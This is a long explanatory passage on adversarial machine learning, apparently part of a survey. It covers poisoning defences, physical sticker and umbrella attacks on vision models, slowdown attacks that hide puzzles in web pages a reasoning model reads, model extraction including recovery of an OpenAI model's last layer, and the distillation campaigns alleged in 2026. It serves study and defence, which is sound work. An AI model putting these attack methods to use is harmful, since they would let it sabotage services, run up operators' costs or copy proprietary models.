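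In practice, the vote might withstand more poisoning than has been proven. If 250 poisoned documents fell evenly into 240 slices, each model would train on about one, and in Souly's experiment even 100 in a single training set failed. But those models were much larger and trained on much more text than a slice would hold, so this is a guess.

A vote among models can guarantee more when the task is easier to learn. Levine and Feizi guaranteed the answers on at least half the test pictures against more than 500 inserted samples for MNIST's handwritten digits, but only nine for CIFAR-10's photographs. A guarantee against 500 needs at least 1,000 models, and these had to divide MNIST's 60,000 training pictures between them, so each learned from 60 at most. Sixty pictures are enough for a model to learn to recognise digits fairly well, but far too few for photographs.

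*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that, in general, if a task needs *n* clean samples and the training set has *N*, no defence can tolerate more than *N*/*n* poisoned samples, up to a constant factor. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets somewhat better guarantees by letting each sample contribute to several of the voting models in a controlled pattern. If the conjecture is right, though, large improvements will have to come from models that learn from less data rather than from better voting schemes.

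### Robust aggregation in federated learning

Several banks might use federated learning to train a shared fraud model without showing one another their customers' payments. The server receives only the banks' updates to the model's parameters. It cannot check where the training records came from or filter them, so it has to look for sabotage in the updates.

When several participants train a model together, the usual method is to average their proposed changes, which gives a single dishonest participant great influence. Suppose four banks propose to change a parameter by 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and a dishonest rival sends −46. The average is −8.4, which makes the model worse. Robust aggregation replaces the average with a statistic that is less sensitive to extreme values. The median of the five numbers is 1.0. A trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values before averaging,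 gives about 0.97.

These methods assume that most participants are honest and that honest updates look alike. Instead of −46, the rival can send 0.9 every time, which no rule based on extremes will reject, and push the model slightly in the same direction over hundreds of rounds. A bank with unusual customers, such as one that serves mainly farmers, may send honest updates that look extreme. If the server discards them, the shared model will work less well for farmers.

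### Why robustness to altered inputs does not help

A proof that the bank's model resists the thief does not cover attacks by the rival, who changes the model itself through its training data. Adversarial training can reinforce the rival's false labels, because it teaches the model to give slightly altered versions of each payment the same label as the original.

A backdoor's trigger arrives in the input, so robustness can help when adding the trigger is a change within Δ. A model that is robust at the original input must then still give the right answer, so the backdoor fails on that input. On CIFAR-10, this robustness would protect against a faint pattern that changes no colour value by more than 8/255. It would not protect against triggers such as a bright patch, a pair of sunglasses or a phrase, and an attacker who knows the limit can choose a trigger that exceeds it.

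Guarantees against poisoning can leave a model open to evasion. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that voting among models protects against backdoors only if the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data. If it would, the attacker can carry out an evasion attack without poisoning anything. Some methods try to protect against both. BagFlip, which Vassilev and colleagues describe, trains models on random samples of the data and adds noise to both training and test inputs.

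Adversarial training can also disturb a model's internal signals instead of its inputs. This variant has made backdoors easier to remove from some language models, even when the defender did not know the trigger, but it is not guaranteed to work.

### Artists who poison their own pictures

Some people poison training data openly and regard it as self-defence. Nightshade, a program that Shawn Shan, Ben Zhao and colleagues at the University of Chicago released in January 2024, makes small changes to a picture so that it still looks like a dog to a person but more like a cat to a model in training. If a developer collects enough of these pictures, an image generator trained on them starts to draw cats when users ask for dogs. The captions stay truthful, so this is clean-label poisoning. Shan's team reported that fewer than 100 pictures could corrupt the output of a leading image generator of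 the time for one chosen subject.

They proposed the program as a last resort against companies that ignore artists' requests not to use their work. It is meant to make using unlicensed pictures so risky that paying for a licence is cheaper. On this view, the artist attacks nobody, because the picture stays on her own website and harms only a developer who copies it without permission.

The comparison with a dye pack is fair for the developer, but poisoning also affects the people who use the model. They get the wrong pictures, though most of them had no part in collecting the data. The artist also can't choose who downloads her work, which might be a university with a legal right to use it or a group building software that describes pictures to blind people. Someone who wanted to corrupt a model out of malice could use the same program. Whether poisoning counts as self-defence depends largely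 on whether the developer had a right to use the picture, which is a copyright dispute that a technical taxonomy can't settle.

Anthropic's argument that the poisoner has to move first applies to artists too. In 2025, researchers presented LightShed, a program that detects nearly all pictures treated with Nightshade and removes most of the effect. An artist can use a stronger program on her next picture, but she can't change the ones developers have already downloaded.

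## Can a running model be sabotaged through its inputs alone?

A saboteur can use inputs alone to make a deployed model misread camera images, become slow or expensive to run, or raise so many false alarms that people ignore it. Unlike an attacker who poisons training data, he does not have to wait for somebody to train on it, so he sees the effect at once and can try again. However, the damage usually ends when the bad inputs stop.

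Strict robustness should be a better defence against attacks that make a model misread camera images than against any other kind of sabotage, because the saboteur changes the image but not its correct label, as when someone puts stickers on a stop sign.

### Stickers on a stop sign

The tiny changes in most robustness research are hard to make on a real object. A camera may not register a faint pattern, a printer may get the colours wrong, and the distance, angle and light vary as a car approaches. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, therefore searched for one visible pattern that would work under many conditions. In simplified form, their program chose the pattern δ that minimised

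λ‖*M*δ‖ + *P*(δ) + the average over *i* of *L*(*f*(*x*i + *T*i(*M*δ)), *y*′).

Here *M* is a mask that keeps the pattern on chosen parts of the sign, and λ sets how heavily the program penalises a large pattern. *P* penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. The *x*i are pictures of the sign from different positions, *T*i turns and scales the pattern to match each picture, and *y*′ is the wrong label the attacker wants.

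The researchers trained two sign classifiers and attacked them with full knowledge of their parameters. In the laboratory they photographed each sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away. On the road they filmed it with a phone from a car moving at up to 20 mph, and classified every tenth frame. Black and white stickers made one classifier read a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit in 100% of the laboratory pictures and 84.8% of the road frames. For the other classifier, the figures were 80% and 87.5%. Stickers that imitated written graffiti worked less often, in 66.67% of the laboratory pictures.

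These figures are for conditions that were easy for the attacker, because the researchers cropped every picture by hand to show just the sign. When they cropped less carefully, the stickers produced the intended label about 70% of the time on one classifier and 60% on the other, though they still produced some wrong label at least 90% of the time. A car also needs an object detector to find the sign in the scene, and this study did not attack detectors.

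### From a misread sign to a missed stop

Gilmer and colleagues point out that a vandal can simply knock the sign over, and argue that a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway. Signs blow down, detectors miss some that nobody has tampered with, and people wear T-shirts with road signs printed on them. If the car can handle this safely, a misread sign should not cause a crash.

Putting stickers on a road sign has some advantages over removing it, since a missing sign is likely to attract a repair crew, while people tend to ignore graffiti. But the stickers must also work against the car's whole driving system, which has turned out to be difficult.

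*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) tested published stop-sign attacks on a simulated driving system with tracking, planning and braking. The attacks hid the sign from the detector in up to 71.2% of cases, but the car never ran a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph because it always recognised the sign before it needed to brake. At 30 mph, for example, the car needed about 15 metres to stop, and at 15 to 20 metres the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames under one attack. The researchers then designed an attack for the distances that mattered, and violations rose by around 70%, presumably in percentage points since the earlier rate was zero. The older attacks had therefore failed partly because of how they were designed.

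Much of the same team later tested attacks on real cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024). They developed patterns on public machine learning models and showed them to four popular car models. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 failed every time. The other two, both with stop signs and on the same car, worked in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that proposed the attacks.

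A likely reason is that three of the four cars remembered a sign until they had passed it. Seeing the sign for one second was enough, even if the researchers then hid it for a minute. Suppose a car takes 20 looks at a sign and the stickers hide it in 90% of them. If the looks were independent, the stickers would have only a 0.9²⁰, or 12%, chance of hiding the sign every time. But memory helps an attacker who wants the car to see a sign that isn't there. A fake sign with a 10% chance of success at each look would have an 88% chance of working at least once in 20 looks.

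Drones have proved easier to sabotage. Some drones follow a person by drawing a box around them in each video frame, moving forward when the box shrinks and back when it grows. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) printed a pattern on an umbrella that makes the tracking model draw the box too small. The drone moves closer, but the box stays too small, so it keeps approaching until it crashes or the person can catch it with a net gun. In flight tests where the researchers had full knowledge of the model, the umbrella worked every time. It also affected three commercial drones whose software they did not know.

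The objection about knocking over the sign is weaker here. A person could hide from the drone under a plain umbrella, but its operator could then select them again. Capturing the drone puts it out of action. The person may also have good reasons to capture it, since stalkers use these drones too.

Some attacks interfere with the camera and leave the scene unchanged. *Banshee* (2026) used sound to disturb a drone's stabilised camera. In flight, the attack made an industrial drone switch to the wrong target 60% of the time, and it required no knowledge of how the drone's software worked. A model that can ignore stickers placed in the scene may still be vulnerable to this kind of attack.

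### Masks, maps and other defences

A developer can try adversarial training on pictures with patches (patterns confined to one part of the image). But according to *IPG* (2025), generating a new patch at every training step is impractical for an object detector, because a patch can appear in so many positions. Programs that try to clean up the picture before it reaches the model have a poor record. In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (2020), Chiang, Ni and colleagues used simple white-box attacks to break most of those they tested, and then proposed the first certified defence against patches.

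*PatchCleanser* (2021) introduced a certified defence that works with any image classifier. It covers part of the picture with a blank mask, gets a label from the classifier, and repeats this with the mask in other positions. The developer chooses the positions so that at least one mask completely hides any patch up to a certain size.

If all the labels agree, PatchCleanser returns that label. If one mask gives a different label from the majority, that mask may be covering the patch, so PatchCleanser keeps it in place and adds a second mask in each position. It returns the unusual label only if every second mask gives that same label. If no unusual label passes this test, it returns the majority label.

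The proof applies to any picture that the classifier labels correctly under every pair of masks before the attack. After the attack, the classifier still gives the right label under the mask that hides the patch, and under any pair that includes that mask. The masks therefore cannot all produce the same wrong label, and a wrong label in the minority will fail the second test because one of the second masks hides the patch.

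*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that PatchCleanser had 83.9% ordinary accuracy on ImageNet and 62.1% certified accuracy against a square patch covering 2% of the picture, wherever the attacker puts it. On a picture of 224 × 224 pixels, the patch is about 32 × 32. The attacker can change every colour value in the patch completely, so the change can have an ℓ2 norm of up to 55. Randomized smoothing can certify only much smaller norms, but its guarantee covers changes spread over the whole picture.

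The guarantee for a single small square would not cover Eykholt's set of separate stickers, or an umbrella that hides most of a person. It also applies only to the picture's label, while a drone must locate the person. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob and Xiang, 2025) extended the method to pictures with several labels, such as a street with both a car and a bicycle, but the labels still don't give the objects' positions.

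Certified detection guarantees a warning if a patch has changed the model's answer, but it doesn't guarantee a correct answer. In *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025) report that their version covers many more images than earlier ones. After a warning, the system needs a fallback, and *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) notes that such methods often have to use it. If a car's fallback is to pull over, a saboteur can stop the car by triggering the warning.

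A second source of information can protect the car without making its vision more robust. With a map of stop signs, the car could brake in the right place even if somebody had put stickers on a sign or knocked it over. Radar and laser sensors can confirm an obstacle ahead, though they are little help in reading a sign. Researchers have fooled or jammed those sensors too, so an attacker might defeat them as well as the car's vision, but would need to do both at the same moment.

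For road signs, the tests on whole systems give only modest support for investing in a more robust model, because tracking and memory, which carmakers probably added for ordinary driving, already defeat many of the published attacks. The case is stronger for camera-only drones, where a wrong bounding box immediately changes the flight path.

### Inputs that waste time and money

An input can sabotage a model by slowing it down, because a correct answer can be useless if it arrives too late. In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) searched for inputs that make a neural network use as much energy or time as possible. The inputs they found increased energy consumption by a factor of 10 to 200 on established vision and language models.

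The amount of computation an image network requires can depend on the picture, because many chips skip multiplications by zero. An ordinary picture produces many zeros inside the network. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) explains that an attacker can choose a picture that produces fewer, so the chip has to do more multiplications. At most, the attacker can make the chip do every multiplication in the network.

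Attackers can waste more computation on language models, because the computation these models need grows with the number of tokens they read and write. Two messages of the same length can contain different numbers of tokens, since a model usually treats a common word as one token but splits an unusual string into several. One message may also lead to a much longer answer than the other. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) describes a test in which a single input increased a commercial translation service's response time from about a millisecond to several seconds. Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022) showed in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* that an attacker can plant a similar slowdown during training, which then affects every input.

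Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, are an obvious target. They can produce long, repetitive reasoning even for 2 + 3, according to *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026). In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) hid unrelated puzzles in pages that a model would read while answering a user's question. The model worked through the puzzle and still answered the question correctly. For one question about landing on Mars, its reasoning grew from 384 tokens to 10,624. On a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, it grew up to 46-fold.

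Long puzzles made models use more tokens than hard ones did. Three models used an average of 21,080 tokens on a Sudoku, but 8,923 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Kumar and colleagues suggest that models keep going longest when they can check each small step and go back if it is wrong.

Kumar and colleagues give a price of $270 per million output tokens for GPT-5.5 Pro. At that price, the cost of the reasoning for the Mars question would rise from 10 cents to $2.87. A user with a flat subscription would see a correct answer and pay nothing extra, so the company that runs the service would pay the difference and might not know why its bill had gone up.

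A delay can matter more than the bill when the model controls a machine. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) describes slowing robots by placing text in view of their cameras. The text had to suggest a problem that needed careful reasoning.

Strict robustness does not prevent these attacks, because the output can stay correct throughout. A limit on time and output suits them better. Shumailov and colleagues similarly propose that designers plan for a network's worst-case energy use instead of its average. A cap of 2,000 tokens would have held the Mars attack to about five times the normal amount of reasoning. It would also cut short the answers to legitimate questions that need more, and Kumar and colleagues warn that users who reach a limit may pay for an incomplete or empty answer. Such answers would still serve a saboteur who wants to stop the service,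 so the developer needs a fallback, such as answering again without the web page.

A rate limit, which restricts how many requests each customer can make, is effective against an attacker who sends computation-heavy inputs directly. It does little about a puzzle on a popular web page, because the computation-heavy requests then come from thousands of honest users. Kumar and colleagues also tested several existing defences and found that most either failed or made the model worse at its task.

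### Flooding a detector with false alarms

In March 2001 the FBI warned about Stick, a program that could overwhelm a network intrusion detector with false alarms. *Strategic Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2008) explains that a detector has to report its alarms to an operator, so an attacker can effectively disable it by flooding the operator with false ones. The operator may then be unable to pick out a real attack.

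*Data Reduction in Intrusion Alert Correlation* (2008) describes how Stick read the list of attack patterns used by Snort, a free detector, and produced traffic to match them. A learned model has no such list, so an attacker has to guess what will set it off. At the bank this is fairly easy, since most people could think of a payment that looks like fraud.

Suppose the bank handles a million payments a day, of which 500 are fraudulent. The model flags 400 of the fraudulent ones, and investigators can review 2,500 flagged payments a day. If the model flags more than that and investigators choose which to review at random, the number of fraudulent payments they review depends heavily on the false-alarm rate, the share of honest payments that the model flags.

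| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | All alarms a day | Share reviewed | Frauds reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2,000 | 2,400 | 100% | 400 |
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 5,400 | 46% | 185 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 10,400 | 24% | 96 |

If the false-alarm rate rises by 0.3 percentage points, investigators miss more than half of the fraud the model has caught. The rival bank could cause this rise by making six unusual but legitimate payments a day from each of its 500 accounts, or 3,000 in all. The share of alarms that are real would also fall from an already low one in six to one in 13, and investigators may stop taking the alarms seriously.

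Adversarial training is a poor defence here. The rival's payments look like fraud but aren't, so a correct model would approve them. If the bank trained its model to do that, thieves could get fraudulent payments approved by making them look the same. Raising the alarm threshold would also make the model miss more fraud.

The bank can limit how many alarms each account generates. If it combined an account's alarms into one case, the rival's 3,000 alarms would become 500 cases. Investigators would then have 2,900 cases and could review 86% of them, including about 345 of the 400 frauds. They could also close the rival's cases faster once they noticed that the same accounts came up every day. A rival with 3,000 accounts could avoid this limit by making one odd payment from each, so the bank would also have to make accounts harder to open.

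## How are models copied through their own answers, and what slows the copying?

In model extraction, an attacker records a model's answers and uses them to build a copy. Strict robustness does not prevent this, and robust training may make a model easier to copy.

### Solving for the parameters

The simplest model to extract is a logistic regression. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the products and a constant β, and converts the total into a probability:

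*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*x* + β)).

With 20 features, the attacker has 21 unknown numbers to find, the 20 weights and the constant. The formula can be turned round to give

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w*·*x* + β,

so every probability the model returns is a linear equation in the unknowns. Twenty-one queries give 21 equations, which have exactly one solution if the queries are independent (no equation follows from the others).

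Suppose the attacker first sets every feature to zero and the model returns 0.12. The constant is then ln(0.12/0.88), or about −1.99. He then sets the first feature to 1 and the model returns 0.27, which corresponds to a total of about −0.99. The difference, 1.0, is the first weight. Nineteen more queries give the other weights. He needs the same number of queries whether the owner trained the model on 500 records or 50 million.

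In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) copied models hosted on commercial services that train models for customers and charge for each prediction. They attacked only models they had trained in their own accounts. On Amazon's service, they used 650 queries, one for each parameter, to copy a model that recognises handwritten digits, which took 70 seconds and cost 7 cents. Copying a model that predicts income took 1,485 queries and cost 15 cents. Both copies agreed with the originals on every input tested.

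Copying a decision tree takes a different method, because there is no equation to solve. A tree puts an input through a series of tests, such as whether the amount is over $400, until the input reaches an endpoint with a label. The service BigML also returned a confidence value, which was usually different at each endpoint, so an attacker can use it to recognise which endpoint an input reached. He changes only the amount, repeatedly halving the range, until he finds where the endpoint changes, and then does the same with the next feature. Tramèr and colleagues used this method to recover a credit-risk tree with 26 endpoints in 1,150 queries, and the spy's budget of 2,000 payments is based on that figure.

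They also copied a small neural network with 2,225 parameters. After 11,125 queries, the copy agreed with the original on more than 99.9% of inputs. At the same rate of five queries per parameter, copying a network with billions of parameters would take tens of billions of queries, and the parameters of larger networks are also harder to solve for.

### Copying the behaviour instead

Most people who copy a large model collect its answers to many questions and train their own model on those answers, rather than trying to recover the original's parameters. This is called distillation, which Toner (2026) defined in testimony to the US Senate as prompting one model to generate training data for a different one. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run.

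Unlike an exact copy, which behaves like the original on every input, a distilled model learns mainly the skills that its examples cover, and it may have a different size and design. Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation, notes that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. Distillation can still transfer selected skills to a smaller system. That would be enough for the bank's spy, who wants a copy that agrees with the original on 95% of payments, however the copy works inside.

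### One layer of a production language model

Exact recovery can still work on part of a large model. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models through the ordinary paid service.

To choose the next token, a language model calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, about 100,000 of them in GPT-4. The last layer produces these scores by multiplying a much shorter list of *h* internal numbers by a matrix *W*, which has one row per token and *h* columns. Every list of scores is therefore a weighted sum of the same *h* columns. If *h* were 2, an attacker could normally build a third list of scores by combining the first two. An attacker who doesn't know *h* can find it by sending prompts until every new list can be built from earlier ones, then counting the lists that couldn't be. On an open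 model with *h* = 2,048, the count stopped growing at 2,048.

The same lists also reveal *W*, up to an unknown mixing of its columns. The mixing can't be determined from the scores, because they stay exactly the same if the columns are mixed and the internal numbers are adjusted to match.

OpenAI's service returned the probabilities of only the five most likely tokens, but it let customers raise the scores of tokens they chose, which has legitimate uses such as keeping a model to a fixed set of answers. Carlini and colleagues could reconstruct the full list of scores by raising the scores of four tokens at a time and comparing them with a fifth.

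| OpenAI model | Cost of finding *h* | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| ada | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI had given permission for the experiment and confirmed that the sizes were right. The researchers did not extract the last layers of the two larger models, and deleted the data from the others. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. One of the paper's proposals is to forbid customers from raising scores and viewing probabilities in the same query, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive but does not stop it.

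The last layer is a small part of the model and has no obvious use on its own. Carlini and colleagues saw no clear way to extend the method to earlier layers. They also asked whether such attacks add much to the threat from distillation. The events of 2026 suggest that distillation is the more pressing concern for companies that sell access to these models.

### The distillation campaigns alleged in 2026

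In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of copying its Claude models' capabilities in breach of its terms (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). It attributed over 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek, and said the three used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in total. Some prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which lets a new model learn from the steps as well as the result. Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, request metadata and other technical traces, and that some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

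OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek that month in a letter to a US House of Representatives committee, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Google also reported attempts to clone its Gemini model but did not name anyone, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning*.

OpenAI's most specific accusation came on 30 September. According to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*, OpenAI saw up to 16,000 requests on 24 and 25 July that used one technique to extract its models' normally hidden reasoning. The requests came from more than 4,000 users, and a later search found over 15,000 users with similar prompts. OpenAI said it had shut the campaign down by 28 July and that nobody had broken into its systems. It linked a core group of the users to Moonshot, but could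 not tell whether all of them were working together.

The three companies that Anthropic accused had not responded publicly when Mint's *American labs say China's AI tigers are copycats* appeared later in February. Moonshot had not answered OpenAI's accusation when The Register covered it, according to Playtech's *OpenAI, supărat că altcineva i-a „copiat tema*. The Chinese government did reply to American officials. Its commerce ministry called the claims groundless and said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, according to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*.

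The ministry was responding to *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI. The agencies named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies in Anthropic's post, and called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. According to CTB with Zhou Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, the US Treasury Secretary had already threatened sanctions in July, but by mid-October the government had not put any of these companies on its trade blacklist over distillation. A bill introduced in Congress later that month would have NIST define distillation attacks and develop voluntary standards against them, according to The Korea Times' *US bill names N. Korea, Iran among countries of concern* (2026).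 In November, Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, argued for another bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which had still not passed.

Khaleej Times notes that distillation itself is not illegal. The companies mainly allege breaches of their terms of service, and critics reply that the companies trained their own models on other people's work without asking.

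Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. Anthropic describes its technical traces but does not reproduce them, and OpenAI also relies on its own records. The agencies' advisory adds official support, but it lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, although R1 came out in early 2025 and GPT-5 in August of that year. The agencies may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models, but they don't explain this.

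Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and Khaleej Times reports that they show that distillation from American models is in mainstream industrial use. This independent evidence makes the general accusation more believable, but it doesn't establish who ran the fraudulent accounts.

It is also unclear how much the accused companies gained. Business Today raises the possibility that Moonshot used OpenAI's models to train Kimi K3. But Moonshot released that model on 16 July, more than a week before the busiest days of the campaign, so the answers collected on those days could not have helped train it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in July that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*.

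### From a copy to a fraud

A thief can also use a copy of the bank's model to test millions of disguised payments without risking a card. If he trained the copy himself, he can calculate its gradients too. An attack that works on the copy will often work on the original, an effect researchers call transfer, because the two models learned similar boundaries between honest and fraudulent payments.

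The best-documented case on a commercial product involved the email security company Proofpoint. In 2019, the researchers Will Pearce and Nick Landers noticed that its filter wrote its scores into email headers. They collected the scores, trained a copy of the filter on them, and used the copy to learn which words made an email look safer or more suspicious. They could then write emails that the real filter scored more favourably. The case is listed in the ATLAS catalogue and the public register of software vulnerabilities. Pearce and Landers were testing the product, but a criminal could have used the same method to send fraudulent mail.

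The bank freezes a card after three refusals, so the thief needed 200 stolen cards to find a working disguise. With a copy of the bank's model, he can search at home, and the bank sees only his final attempts. If each disguise that gets past the copy has an even chance of getting past the bank, he needs two attempts on average, and a single card, which allows three, is enough seven times out of eight.

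Even if the copy agrees with the original on 95% of payments, his disguises will not succeed 95% of the time. The two models are most likely to disagree about borderline payments, and a disguise that only just fools the copy is borderline. He can improve his chances by choosing disguises that the copy scores well below the threshold, but a disguise that fools the copy is still far from certain to fool the original. Cartella's team got only six of their 44 altered transactions past a commercial fraud detector without a human check.

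### Returning less detail

Proofpoint could easily have prevented that attack by withholding the scores, because the people who received the emails didn't need them. The bank already withholds its scores.

An attacker who sees only labels can still extract a linear model. He can vary an input until the answer flips, where *w*·*x* + β is close to zero, which again gives him an equation. He can also train a rough copy, query the original on the inputs where the copy is least certain, and retrain. With this second method, Tramèr and colleagues needed an average of 827 queries to match linear models on over 99% of inputs. When they could see probabilities, they needed an average of 41 for a perfect match. Withholding the scores therefore meant that copying took about 20 times as many queries, but the spy can still easily make 827. They did not test label-only attacks on decision trees and expected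 the retraining method to work poorly on them, so the bank may be somewhat safer if it uses trees.

Rounding the probabilities helps less. The worked example already rounded them to two decimal places, and the first weight must still lie between 0.93 and 1.07. More queries would narrow that range.

No restriction of this kind can stop the leak entirely. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit. If the 20-feature model stores each of its 21 parameters in 32 bits, an attacker needs at least 672 such answers to determine them all exactly, compared with 21 answers of 32 bits each. The bank can make an attacker send more queries by making each answer less informative, but an answer that revealed nothing about the model's decision would be useless to the customer. An attacker who wants only an imitation can also use every question and its answer as a training example, however little the answer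 reveals about the parameters.

Companies that sell access to language models have less room to cut detail from the answers, because customers pay for the detailed text. They can hide the model's intermediate reasoning, though OpenAI's account of the July campaign describes an attempt to get around this. CTB with Zhou Zhou report that Anthropic responded to distillation in October by preventing users from editing the conversation history, which had been a way to draw out reasoning.

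### Limits, account checks and detection

Query limits work best against someone with one account. Anthropic's figures average about 690 exchanges per fraudulent account, which a busy programmer might send in a few weeks. OpenAI's July figures average at most four requests per user over two days. A limit low enough to stop either campaign would make the service useless to ordinary customers.

The company can instead make accounts harder to obtain. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China and has tightened its checks on accounts for students, security researchers and start-ups. But it also describes resellers who replace each banned account with a new one, including a network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Account checks make copying more expensive, just as they would make it more expensive for the rival to cause false alarms at the bank.

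Detection across accounts is more promising. Tens of thousands of near-identical requests for help with data analysis look suspicious when they come from hundreds of accounts that share payment methods, even if each request looks innocent on its own. The NSA, CISA and FBI also advise companies to look for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance. At the bank, 2,000 small payments to a shop that has just opened should attract attention. The spy could spread the payments over many real shops, but then he would not get his money back.

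Detection can flag legitimate customers, because a company that uses a language model to process 50,000 invoices also sends 50,000 similar requests. Resellers can hide distillation by mixing it with the traffic of genuine customers. Carlini and colleagues warn that earlier detectors of malicious queries have often failed against attackers who adapted to them. There may also be no suspicious requests to detect, because some developers buy records of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

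The three agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers, to make them less useful for training a model. This works only as well as the company can detect copying. An honest customer wrongly suspected of copying would pay for worse answers and might never find out why.

### Watermarks and fingerprints

A watermark is a pattern that the owner puts in a model's answers and that a copy will inherit. It may help the owner prove copying later, though it does not prevent it. Suppose the bank uses a secret rule to choose ten of the spy's 2,000 payments and gives wrong answers to those ten. If an independently built model had a 5% chance of making each of those mistakes, its chance of making at least five would be about one in 16,000. A suspect model that makes five or more is therefore probably a copy.

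But the bank doesn't know who the spy is, so it would have to treat everyone the same way. If it gave wrong answers to ten payments in every 2,000, it would make 5,000 wrong decisions a day among a million payments. Language models can carry a less harmful mark, because there are many good ways to word an answer. The model can choose tokens from a secret list slightly more often, and a model trained on enough of its text may come to favour the same tokens. A copier can weaken the mark by rewording the text before training.

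A fingerprint uses peculiarities the model already has, so the owner need not change any answers. For a classifier, she can search for altered inputs that fool her own model and transfer to copies of it, but not to models trained independently. The copier can change these peculiarities by training the copy further, particularly on altered inputs. Fingerprints of language models can also be disputed, because a model may have learned another model's characteristic phrases from the public web, where such text is now common.

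Watermarks and fingerprints both require the owner to find the copy and query it. The owner can do this when a competitor sells the copy as a product, but a thief who uses a copy of a bank's model only to rehearse frauds will never give the bank access to it.

### Stealing the file

An intruder who copies a model's parameters, or weights, gets the complete model without sending a query and can examine it with full white-box access. Distillation produces a model with its own weights and only some of the original's abilities. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations therefore overstated what distillation provides when he told Mint that through it China is "in effect, stealing the weights" of America's best models.

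Measures that restrict or monitor queries do not apply when someone steals the file containing the model's weights. A fingerprint, or a watermark that the owner trained into the weights, could still help identify the stolen model later. Preventing the theft requires ordinary computer security, which means limiting access to the file to a few people, encrypting it, and closely controlling the machines that hold it.

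The size of the file helps the defender somewhat. A model with a trillion parameters stored at 8 bits each takes up a terabyte, which can be sent in a little over two hours at a gigabit per second. If the machines that hold the weights can send out only ten megabits per second, the transfer takes more than nine days, which gives the company more time to notice. This limit would not stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a disk.

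## How do models leak their training data, and what does differential privacy guarantee?

The spy may want the customer records behind a model more than the model itself. Suppose the bank has a second model, which predicts whether people who fall behind on a loan will repay it. The bank trained it only on customers who had fallen behind, so anyone who can establish that a neighbour's record was in the training data learns that the neighbour fell behind on a loan. Working out whether a record was in the training data is called membership inference. In training-data extraction, the spy gets a model to reproduce the records themselves.

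Strict robustness prevents neither attack. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019) examines the risk that robust training makes membership inference easier.

### How training leaves a trace

Training reduces a model's loss on its training examples, so the loss is usually lower on those than on new ones. In Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, a classifier trained on half of CIFAR-10 correctly labelled all its training pictures but only 92% of new ones.

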